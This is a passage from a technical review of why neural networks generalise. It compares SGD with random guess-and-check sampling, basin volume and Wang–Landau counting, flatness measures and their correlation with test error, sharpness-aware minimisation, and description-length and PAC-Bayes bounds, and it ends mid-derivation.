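Rescaling a layer leaves every label unchanged, so it doesn't affect guess-and-check. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as guess-and-check. In this setting, solutions as good as SGD's are a small minority of those that fit the data, so the majority claim fails if "generalising well" means matching SGD. But typical random solutions still scored 33 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing labels, compared with 46 points for SGD.

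In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from weights that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary starting points. SGD therefore moves through the solutions that fit the training data towards better ones, instead of stopping at a typical one.

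Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network, to see which trends came from the architecture and which from SGD. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD. With guess-and-check, they generalised about as well as narrower ones, apart from a slight improvement for LeNet on CIFAR-10. The chance that random weights fit the data did not change with width. Adding layers consistently made generalisation worse with guess-and-check, while with SGD it got worse or stayed the same. They conclude that the benefit of width came from SGD and the harm from depth from the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

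Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check improves with width at equal normalised loss. They divided the output by the product of the layers' weight norms, which overstates how sensitive the output is to the input, and this overstatement can grow as layers get wider. When Peleg and Hein divided by the largest sensitivity found on the actual images, accuracy at equal loss fell with width. Because the apparent improvement came from the choice of normalisation, Peleg and Hein relied mainly on average test accuracy.

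### Comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling

Guess-and-check is a form of Bayesian inference. If the prior is the distribution of starting weights, and the likelihood is 1 for weights that fit every example and 0 for all others, the posterior is the prior restricted to those that fit. Guess-and-check draws exact samples from this posterior.

Mingard and colleagues compared this kind of sampling with SGD in 2021, on larger problems than guess-and-check can handle. The comparison is between how often SGD produces a function that fits the data and how probable that function is under the Bayesian posterior. As Scherlis and Belrose summarise the result, SGD may be an approximate Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute. This would support the selection claim, because a function's posterior probability is proportional to the volume of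 weights that compute it.

Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this work requires infinitely wide networks. This matters because the gap between SGD and random sampling grew with width in the networks they tested. The two probabilities could also match approximately but still differ systematically, because SGD could produce mostly high-probability functions and reach the better ones among them more often than Bayesian sampling would.

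Scherlis and Belrose use the Bayesian picture to suggest why optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than SGD. They regard these optimisers as rough versions of natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs. Such an optimiser partly cancels the advantage of functions that occupy more of weight space. If volume is responsible for good generalisation, cancelling that advantage should make generalisation worse. They did not test this explanation.

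### Counting solutions with the Wang–Landau method

E. Yang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the freezing experiments, reached a more favourable result in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's team used techniques for simulating moving atoms, known as molecular dynamics, to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their classification and regression models, most of the volume at low training loss had test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. They call this a high-entropy advantage. In one example, it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

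This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, but the two teams used very different amounts of data. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied training sets of intermediate size. Guess-and-check is infeasible at these sizes, because random labels would match all 600 examples in a ten-class problem with probability 10^(−600). They instead used the Wang–Landau method, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy.

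To make counting possible, every weight is either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2^N settings. Let g(A,Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Visiting settings at random would almost never reach the rare ones that fit all the training data. The Wang–Landau method corrects for this by making common combinations harder to enter:

1. Start with a rough estimate, g = 1 for every combination of A and Q. Set a visit counter for each combination to zero, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
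2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the new combination (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate g for the current combination by f, and add 1 to its counter.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all combinations have similar counts, for example until the lowest count is at least 80% of the average. Then reset the counters, replace f with √f and continue.
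6. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

The method corrects its own errors. If the estimate for some combination is too low, the walk enters it too often in step 3, and step 4 then raises the estimate. When g is right, the walk visits each setting with probability proportional to 1/g, so it spends equal time in every combination. If one combination has 1,000 times as many settings as another, the walk visits each of those settings a thousandth as often. Reducing f makes the corrections smaller.

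Pakman and colleagues ran four or six such walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy, occasionally swapping settings between them. The largest model took 645 hours, even though the walks covered only networks with at most five training errors and a range of 10 percentage points of test accuracy around the peak. Among the settings that fit every training image, the counts fell so quickly on both sides of the peak that a random sample would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. Guess-and-check would therefore achieve the accuracy at the peak if it were feasible to run.

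### How the gap changes with more data

The team used three small convolutional networks with between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights. They trained them on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with minibatches, using a method adapted to binary weights. The table gives the advantage of minibatch training over random sampling in percentage points of test accuracy:

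| Data and model | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

In every row, the advantage was much smaller at 600 examples than at 30. Between 300 and 600, it rose slightly in three of the six rows, but by much less than the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data accumulate. That conclusion would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of E. Yang's team.

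The conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as both methods improve. The team also tested full-batch training. With the base model on MNIST, it made 42% fewer errors than random sampling at 30 examples, 50% fewer at 300 and 54% fewer at 600, so its relative advantage grew with more data. On Fashion-MNIST, its relative advantage shrank from 40% to 28%. The narrowing gap in percentage points therefore doesn't show that random sampling would eventually catch up.

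In 16 of the 18 comparisons, full-batch training beat random sampling by a larger margin than minibatch training did. The remaining advantage therefore doesn't require minibatch noise, which agrees with Geiping's finding that full-batch training can match SGD. Some other property of gradient training must be responsible for it.

The counts of fitting networks also became more concentrated around their peak as the training set grew, which makes it harder to judge whether trained networks were becoming more typical. If the logarithm of the count falls quadratically away from the peak, a network's rarity depends on the square of its distance from the peak times the curvature there. For the base model on MNIST, that distance fell from 11.7 to 6.7 points between 300 and 600 examples, so its square fell by a factor of about three. If the curvature had also tripled, the solutions SGD found would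 have been just as rare as before.

Random sampling did better with wider models than with the base models in five of six comparisons, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets. They also stress that binary networks of this size differ from ordinary ones. Binary weights make volume easy to define, because every region contains a finite number of settings, but they leave no continuous basins. The experiment tests the majority claim but provides no direct evidence about whether training favours large basins.

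### Volume and the size of the training set

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* studies the role of data by measuring individual basins. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution to the smaller problem too, but training on only those 60 images never finds it. The fully connected MNIST network reached 97.7% test accuracy when trained on all the images and 67.5% when trained on 60.

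To test whether volume could explain this, the team trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the volume of each network's basin in the loss landscape of the small dataset. The solution trained on the small dataset had the largest volume, but solutions trained on more data generalised far better. The selection claim can explain why training misses these better solutions, since their basins are smaller. The same result counts against the majority claim when data are scarce, because the largest basins found belonged to solutions that generalised poorly.

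Confidence could also explain part of this difference. A network trained only on the 60 images may fit them more confidently than one trained on 60,000, so its loss has further to rise before reaching the basin's threshold. The team reports similar results with other thresholds, but changing the threshold doesn't fully correct for a difference in starting loss.

When the team added images to the data used to compute the loss, the basins that had been largest shrank fastest and often disappeared, because their networks misclassified the new images. A basin that had been relatively small then became the largest. Adding data usually reduces volume. If we count only weights that classify every example correctly, each new example can remove solutions but can't add any. With an average loss, volume can occasionally grow, as it did when the team added images mostly from classes that a network already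 handled well.

For image classification, the volume of the minimum found at each dataset size followed a power law over three orders of magnitude. If r is the largest distance that a sampled random direction travels before leaving the basin, and D is the number of training examples, then

r ∝ D^α, so that V ∝ D^(αn)

where n is the number of weights and α is negative. Ten times as much data therefore multiplies r by 10^α:

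| Network and data | α | Effect on r of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.085 | × 0.82 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.184 | × 0.66 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.234 | × 0.58 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | −0.339 | × 0.46 |

With 100,000 weights and α = −0.184, ten times as much data reduces the volume by about 18,000 orders of magnitude. On each dataset, the convolutional network generalised better and its basins shrank more slowly. The team suggests that when an architecture suits the data, its landscape on a small sample is closer to the one it would have with unlimited data, so new examples change it less. But the team estimated r from a sample of random directions, so the power law may not hold for the true volume.

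The pattern did not hold on two other tasks. On the Swiss roll and on arithmetic modulo 97, the minimum found with a larger dataset sometimes had a smaller volume than minima from even larger datasets, and there was no sign of a power law. The differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. The paper also argues that small basins can have a large total volume if there are enough of them. That is true, but nobody counted the basins. If a large basin counts as support for the hypothesis, and a small one can always be explained by assuming there are many others like it, then measuring single basins can't refute the hypothesis.

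In modular arithmetic, extending a run from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply while basin volume steadily fell. The team considers this consistent with the volume hypothesis, because training found the larger basins earlier. But training then moved to smaller basins, so volume at most explains where training goes first in this task.

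### Is volume only another name for simplicity?

Pakman and colleagues argue that the majority claim is a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation. An architecture gives some functions a larger share of weight space than others. If each weight in the two-weight network is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, five of the nine possible settings compute the simplest function, which is always zero, while two copy the input and two reverse its sign. Pakman and colleagues cite 2019 work by Pérez and colleagues suggesting that, in larger networks, a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

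They also object that volume alone can't determine which solutions generalise. If every test image of a 0 in Peleg and Hein's experiment were labelled 7, and every 7 labelled 0, the training data, the networks and all the volumes would stay the same, but guess-and-check would score 17.2% instead of 82.8%. Large volume goes with good generalisation only if a large share of the architecture's possible weight settings produce functions like the one that generates the data.

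Pakman and colleagues trace a quantitative version of this argument to Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024). If random weights compute the correct function with probability p, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. It therefore in effect chooses among 1/p functions, so the number of examples it needs grows with log(1/p) rather than with the number of weights.

The same reasoning gives a condition for the majority claim. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Averaged over possible training sets, all such bad functions together therefore keep a volume of at most e^(−εn). The correct function always fits and keeps its volume p, so

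(average volume of bad solutions) / (volume of correct ones) ≤ e^(−εn)/p

With p = 10^(−6) and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.01 for 184 examples, so correct solutions dominate. For 16 examples, the limit is about 200,000, which guarantees nothing. This is one reason to expect the majority claim to fail on Peleg and Hein's tiny training sets and to become more accurate with more data. The calculation assumes error-free labels and a network that can represent the correct function exactly. For realistic tasks, p is unknown and could be extremely small.

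The argument applies to random sampling and does not show that gradient training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume. Even if an architecture is strongly biased towards simple functions, the optimiser could reach an unusual part of the set of solutions that fit the data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), a theoretical study of guess-and-check in matrix factorisation, treats the question as open for wide and deep networks. Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test that measures the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so comparing it with the volume of the final basin would test whether training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume.

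## Experiments on whether flatter minima generalise better

Measuring sharpness takes far less computation than estimating basin volume, so researchers can measure it in thousands of trained networks and check whether the flatter ones generalise better. A correlation doesn't show that flatness causes good generalisation, because the step size or another training setting could cause both. Other experiments change flatness deliberately and look for a change in test error. These come closer to testing causation, as long as the method doesn't affect test error in some other way.

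### How a rank correlation works

Different flatness measures have different units, and there is no reason to expect test error to rise in proportion to any of them. Most studies therefore compare rankings, using Kendall's coefficient τ:

1. Measure the sharpness and test error of every network.
2. For each pair of networks, check whether the sharper one has the higher test error. If it does, the pair agrees. If it has the lower error, the pair disagrees.
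3. Subtract the number of disagreeing pairs from the number of agreeing ones, and divide by the total number of pairs.

Suppose four networks, in order of increasing sharpness, have test errors of 5%, 7%, 6% and 9%. The sharper network has the higher error in every pair except the middle two, which is five of the six pairs, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A τ of 1 means that the two rankings match, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they order as many pairs the same way as the opposite way. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that they order 70% of pairs the same way.

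### Sharpness does well on average

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) applied this method to more than 40 measures. They varied batch size, step size, depth, width, weight decay, the optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They used three values of each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks.

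They stopped each run when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, and discarded the few networks that never reached it. This held training loss nearly fixed, which matters because curvature falls as a network becomes more confident. They ranked the networks by generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error. Since training accuracy was above 99%, this was almost the same as ranking them by test error.

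The experiments measured sharpness by how far the weights could move before training error exceeded 10%, either in the worst direction or under random noise. One version of the measure scaled each weight's perturbation to the weight's size.

A single τ for all the networks can mislead. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure which knew only a network's depth, and otherwise guessed, would reach an overall τ of 0.36. They therefore also computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in one setting, then averaged over groups and settings. By this average, the depth-only measure scores just 0.11. The table gives some of their results, including those for four of the seven settings:

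| Measure | Step size | Batch size | Depth | Dropout | Average over all seven settings | Overall τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 percentage points | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

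The scaled sharpness measure predicted the effect of changing one setting about as well as a slightly noisy measurement of the generalisation gap. It was worse at comparing networks that differed in several settings. When only dropout changed, unscaled sharpness usually ranked the networks the wrong way round.

Even within a group of three, the one setting that changes could affect sharpness and generalisation separately. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper helps predict which has the larger generalisation gap, once the values of up to two settings are known. In the least favourable case, scaled sharpness removed about 5% of the uncertainty over which gap was larger. The true gap with an error of 5 percentage points added did no better. But they couldn't hold all seven settings fixed, because then nothing would have varied, so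 the remaining five could still explain the association.

### No measure works in every setting

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages hide failures. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, again to a fixed cross-entropy. Each comparison changed only one of step size, network width, network depth, dataset and number of training examples. Ten random seeds for each of the two settings gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. After discarding pairs whose difference was too small to distinguish from noise, they calculated the sign error, which is the share of the remaining pairs that a measure ranks wrongly.

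Dziugaite and colleagues judged each of 24 generalisation measures by its worst comparison. Every measure, including those based on flatness, ranked all the pairs wrongly in at least one comparison. One flatness measure with scaled perturbations did well when network depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

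On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, whereas Jiang's team had found several that predicted it well. The two teams used different ranges of settings, and most of Jiang's networks used dropout while none of Dziugaite's did. So the success of a flatness measure depends partly on which networks researchers compare. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

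Judging by the worst case lets one bad comparison outweigh thousands of good ones. That is too strict for a rule of thumb but suits a proposed explanation, because if low sharpness were what makes networks generalise, its effect shouldn't reverse when a network gains one layer.

### Larger networks and unfamiliar data

Networks of different depths have different loss landscapes, so comparing their flatness is questionable. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples. They used adaptive sharpness, which cancels the effect of rescaling layers. They also repeated the measurements after dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation, so that a network would not look flatter just because it was more confident.

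One test used 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. All had learned from ImageNet, but with different amounts of dropout, weight decay and image alteration. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without the adjustment for confidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, as well as fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text, and BERT, a language model. (Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a new task.)

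Overall, sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the step size than with generalisation. This could explain why the studies conflict. Large steps keep training out of sharp minima, as the stability limit implies, so flatness would correlate with good generalisation in experiments where large steps lower test error and with poor generalisation where they raise it.

In several cases, the sharper networks consistently had lower error on data from a different distribution than the training data, contrary to the common intuition that flat minima should cope better with such data. Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which they knew what determined generalisation, and found that the right sharpness measure depended heavily on the data.

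Unlike Jiang's networks, theirs did not all stop at the same training loss, which weakens the comparison. A network trained with heavy dropout or on altered images may not be at a minimum of the loss on the original images. If it isn't, its worst-case sharpness depends partly on the size of the gradient.

More recent studies still find positive correlations. Taleghani and colleagues report a strong correlation between relative flatness and generalisation in families of convolutional networks. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* found an association between test performance and its upper bound on λmax. About 90% of the critical points in that study, 317 in all, had low bounds, and the rest were outliers with very high bounds and distorted decision boundaries. Such an association can come mainly from a few outliers, in which case the bound wouldn't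 help to choose among ordinary solutions.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM, the best-known method of training for flatness, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, describes each update in this order:

1. Compute the minibatch gradient g at the current weights w.
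2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at this higher point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary step with the gradient from step 3.

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. To see what the detour achieves, expand the gradient at the higher point for small ρ:

∇L_B(w + ρg/‖g‖) ≈ g + ρH_B g/‖g‖

Here L_B is the minibatch loss and H_B is its Hessian. The last term is ρ times the gradient of ‖g‖, so SAM approximately minimises L_B + ρ‖g‖. Geiping's team added a similar penalty to full-batch training, but used the squared length of the gradient.

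In the two-weight network, suppose η = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and the weights are (4, 0.26), so that the output is 0.04 too high. The climb moves the weights to about (4.007, 0.36), where the output is 0.44 too high. The update applies the gradient at that point to the original weights and moves them to about (3.998, 0.242), where the output is 0.03 too low. They are now on the other side of the valley, which an ordinary step would not have reached.

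SAM therefore keeps bouncing across the valley even with no minibatch noise. For small η, each update also multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηρ². At these settings the imbalance halves in roughly 3,000 steps, and the weights drift towards (1, 1). Sharpness falls from 16 to about 2, but the network still computes nearly the same function. SAM can thus minimise sharpness without affecting generalisation.

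In larger networks, SAM often improves test accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues say it is particularly useful for vision transformers, citing work by Chen and colleagues on networks of ImageNet scale. Chen and colleagues also suggested that ordinary training takes these transformers to very sharp minima. But Chang and Khanna point out that no unified theory yet explains why SAM helps across different data and architectures.

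An improvement under SAM shows that the procedure works, but not that lower sharpness is the reason. Deng and Pang cite 2023 work by Wen, Li and Ma showing that lower sharpness can't be the whole explanation. Earlier, Andriushchenko and Flammarion stressed the importance of computing sharpness on small groups of examples rather than the whole training set. Like Geiping's penalty, SAM on small groups discourages disagreement between examples, which could affect generalisation separately from the flatness of the average loss.

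In Deng and Pang's own 900 classifiers, λmax generally kept falling as the radius ρ grew, even with architecture, batch size and step size held fixed, but too large a radius could reduce test accuracy. This shows more directly that reducing λmax further doesn't guarantee better generalisation. Flatness may still have helped, but some other effect of a large radius, such as poorer optimisation, may have outweighed the benefit.

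### Better generalisation with a larger λmax

In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), Yoshida and Miyato found that a change in training can raise λmax without making test error worse, which is some evidence that a high λmax is not itself harmful. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with and without regularisation (extra terms that discourage overfitting) and estimated λmax by power iteration.

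Without regularisation, larger batches led to a larger λmax, as Keskar's team had reported. But the regularised networks tended to have a larger λmax than the unregularised ones and still generalised better. Yoshida and Miyato concluded that λmax was not a useful predictor of generalisation.

Weight scale may explain part of this. Many regularisers shrink weights, and shrinking the weights that feed into batch normalisation raises the curvature without changing the function the network computes. The experiment is therefore evidence against λmax as a cause of poor generalisation, but not necessarily against a measure that corrects for scale.

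According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur et al., 2022) showed that λmax doesn't always predict generalisation, even among networks trained by standard methods. Exceptions therefore don't come only from unusual regularisers.

### Pushing training away from flatness

Jiang and colleagues warned that it is hard to interpret a lack of improvement from training for flatness. Ordinary training may already favour flat minima, so that an explicit reward for flatness adds little, and experimenters cannot simply switch that tendency off.

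Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, avoided this difficulty by rewarding sharpness instead. They used the relative flatness κ of Petzka's team, which is low for flat solutions. Their experiments began with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. The delay lets researchers separate the changes that accompany generalisation from those that accompany memorisation.

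In one experiment, a small transformer trained for a million steps on half of the possible sums in modular arithmetic. κ stayed high while the network was memorising, then dropped sharply around when validation accuracy rose. Neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features to cluster tightly by class, began earlier, during memorisation.

Han and colleagues then intervened on each property in turn. To suppress neural collapse, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a term that rewarded loose clusters. Neither accuracy nor κ changed noticeably. To suppress flatness, they trained on

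cross-entropy − c·κ

where c is a positive constant, so that a larger κ lowered the total. They computed κ by a closed-form expression for the last layer. In some runs they removed the term partway through, after which validation accuracy rose sharply. In others they kept it to the end. The table shows the approximate accuracies they reported, and κ in the runs where they removed the term:

| Network and data | Best validation accuracy | Accuracy with the term kept throughout | κ just before removal | κ at the end |
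|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 1.9 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% | 22,213 | 313 |

They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, though elsewhere in the paper they call it "potentially necessary". They don't regard it as sufficient. The theory behind κ also requires the features of the training data to be representative of new data. A flat network without such features can still generalise badly.

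These experiments show that the added term harms generalisation. It is less clear whether the harm comes from sharpness, because the term also opposes fitting the labels. κ shrinks when predictions are very confident, so the term rewards unsure predictions, while cross-entropy rewards confident ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and say it makes training in sharp regions hard to stabilise. The neural collapse experiment is a useful control because it shows that not every added term hurts accuracy, but loosening clusters didn't interfere with fitting the labels in the same way.

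Flatness was at most necessary for the best accuracy in these experiments, not for generalisation as such. With the term in place throughout, the vision transformer still classified about 38% of images correctly, where guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. The best accuracies were also modest. For comparison, Geiping's SGD run had reached 95.7% on CIFAR-10.

### Repeating the flatness experiment

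Opazo objected that the proxy in Han's training can change even when the network's predictions do not. Opazo also repeated the long CIFAR-10 experiment with five pairs of runs. In each pair, one run used the added term and the other used cross-entropy alone.

Before Opazo removed the term, validation accuracy was on average 10.6 percentage points below that of the paired run. After removal it rose by 11.9 points. The harm and the recovery are therefore reproducible. But the schedule also changed the optimiser at the same time, so removing the term may not fully explain the recovery.

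Grokking requires a network to fit its training data while still doing badly on new data. Opazo required both memorisation and a gap of at least ten points from the paired run. None of the five runs met both conditions. Three memorised the training data but had too small a gap, and two had a large enough gap but didn't memorise the data. In those two, the term had interfered with learning the training set, so their low accuracy isn't good evidence about how sharp solutions generalise.

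With Han's code and three published random seeds, accuracy fell and then recovered in every run, but only one run met both conditions. Versions of the term that don't depend on the irrelevant part of the weights met both conditions in one of five runs and two of five. On modular addition, no run showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, although three had not begun to generalise when the experiment ended at step 100,000. Opazo concludes that these results leave open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

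Han and colleagues note that penalising flatness delays generalisation, but encouraging it doesn't substantially improve generalisation. They take this as a sign that SGD already finds flat enough solutions. But the same results would appear if flatness had little effect and the penalty simply disrupted training.

### Language models and transfer

Han and colleagues applied the same method while fine-tuning two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, on SST-5, a set of sentences labelled with five grades of sentiment. Rewarding sharpness again delayed generalisation. These runs started from pre-trained weights, so the effect isn't limited to networks trained from scratch, but the same doubts about the added term apply. In their correlation study, Andriushchenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another, and found that sharpness did not reliably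 predict generalisation.

Flatness before fine-tuning might matter for how well a model performs on later tasks. Taleghani and colleagues cite a study which found that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on these tasks, and that flatness correlated more strongly with performance than pre-training loss did.

Comparing models at equal pre-training loss rules out the explanation that the flatter model transfers better because it learned its first task better. If each model sees its pre-training data only once, equal loss on new batches also means equal generalisation on that task, so any remaining advantage of the flatter model must lie in how useful its features are on other tasks. But the models must still differ in something that makes one flatter, such as their size, optimiser or length of training, and that difference could itself improve transfer. Separating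 the effect of flatness from the effect of that difference would require changing the flatness of a single pre-trained model while keeping its predictions on the pre-training data the same, and then fine-tuning both versions.

For even that test to compare transfer fairly, the step size would have to be tuned separately for each version, because versions that make identical predictions can respond differently to further training. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (4, ¼) make identical predictions. If a new task changes the target from 1 to 1.2, one step of gradient descent with η = 0.05 raises the output from 1 to about 1.02 at (1, 1) and to about 1.16 at (4, ¼). The sharper copy adapts faster here, but a larger step size for the flatter copy would remove most of the difference.

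## Proofs that flatness helps and constructions where it fails

A theorem can cover every solution of a given flatness, however training reached it, unlike a correlation measured across trained networks. The two most general arguments that flatness helps both depend on how precisely one must specify the weights.

### Counting bits

Suppose every weight lies between −8 and 8, and a network still labels all its training examples correctly if each weight moves by up to ¼. We can then round the weights to a grid with spacing ½. This leaves 32 possible values per weight, or 5 bits. In a narrower basin that tolerates moves of only 1/32, the spacing must be 1/16, which leaves 256 values, or 8 bits. With 1,000 weights, the two networks take 5,000 and 8,000 bits. (Stating the grid spacing takes a few more.)

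A short description limits overfitting because few networks have one. At most 2^k networks have descriptions of k bits. As in the earlier argument about random sampling, a network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs fits N random examples with probability below e^(−εN), so the chance that any such network among the 2^k does so is below 2^k · e^(−εN). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

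ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the 5,000-bit network has an error of at most 6.9%, and the 8,000-bit network at most 11.1%.

The argument gives a guarantee for networks with short descriptions, but it doesn't show that networks with long descriptions generalize poorly. In the two-weight network, keeping the output within 0.1 of its target allows a grid spacing of 0.1 at (1, 1) but only about 0.047 at (4, ¼), so describing the weights at (4, ¼) takes about one more bit per weight. Both pairs of weights compute the same function, so the guarantee for the shorter description covers both. A flat minimum can also have a long description if its weights are large. A range ten times as wide adds 3.3 bits per weight, more than the 3 bits that the wider basin saved.

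### The PAC-Bayes bound

The second argument replaces rounding with random noise. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a theorem that implies the following. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training examples, every distribution Q over weights satisfies

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1)) ]

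- Q is usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The network draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction.
- ê(Q) is its average error on the training set, and e(Q) its average error on new data.
- P, the prior, is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the training data.
- KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from P, which plays the role of the description length.

Suppose Q adds noise of standard deviation σ to each of n weights w, and P is a Gaussian with centre w₀ and standard deviation s. Then

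KL(Q‖P) = n[ln(s/σ) − ½ + σ²/(2s²)] + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²)

Flatness matters because it determines how large σ can be before the training error ê(Q) rises. Noise raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace, so σ can be ten times larger at a minimum with a hundredth of the trace for the same rise in loss. With 1,000 weights and s = 1, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the first part of the divergence from 4,105 to 1,808 nats. If the weights are at the prior's centre, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this reduces the square-root term from 0.20 to 0.135.

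The last part of the formula can cancel this gain. If each weight at the flatter minimum lies 2.14 from the prior's centre, the distance adds about 2.3 nats per weight, as much as the extra noise removed. A flat minimum far from the prior may therefore have no better guarantee than a sharp one near it.

For large networks, such bounds are often vacuous, meaning they allow an error of 100%. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, keeping the square-root term below 0.2 requires a divergence under about 4,000 nats, or 0.004 per weight. Nearly all the weights must then tolerate noise about as wide as the prior.

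Dziugaite and Roy searched for such a distribution directly, starting from a solution found by SGD. They adjusted the centre and a separate noise level for each weight to minimise the sum of the training loss under noise and the square-root term. On a two-class version of MNIST, their PAC-Bayes bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%. These bounds were informative, since guessing would give about 50% error, but loose compared with a bound of about 3% computed from held-out data.

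These bounds apply to the randomised network, not to the exact weights SGD found. They show that SGD's solutions lay near large regions of low error, but Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether SGD necessarily leads to such regions.

### When every flattest solution generalises

Neither general argument determines whether the flattest solutions of a particular network generalize well. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, answer this question for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. An example in their data has d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and its target is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and compare only solutions that fit the data exactly.

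If the hidden units have no biases, every flattest solution generalises. Once the number of training examples N exceeds a constant times d log d, its expected squared error is at most of order d/N, up to logarithmic factors. A standard approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights needs on the order of d² examples.

The proof shows that low sharpness keeps the weights small. For the loss ½(output − target)², a hidden unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v adds

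h² + v²‖x‖² ≥ 2|v| · h · ‖x‖

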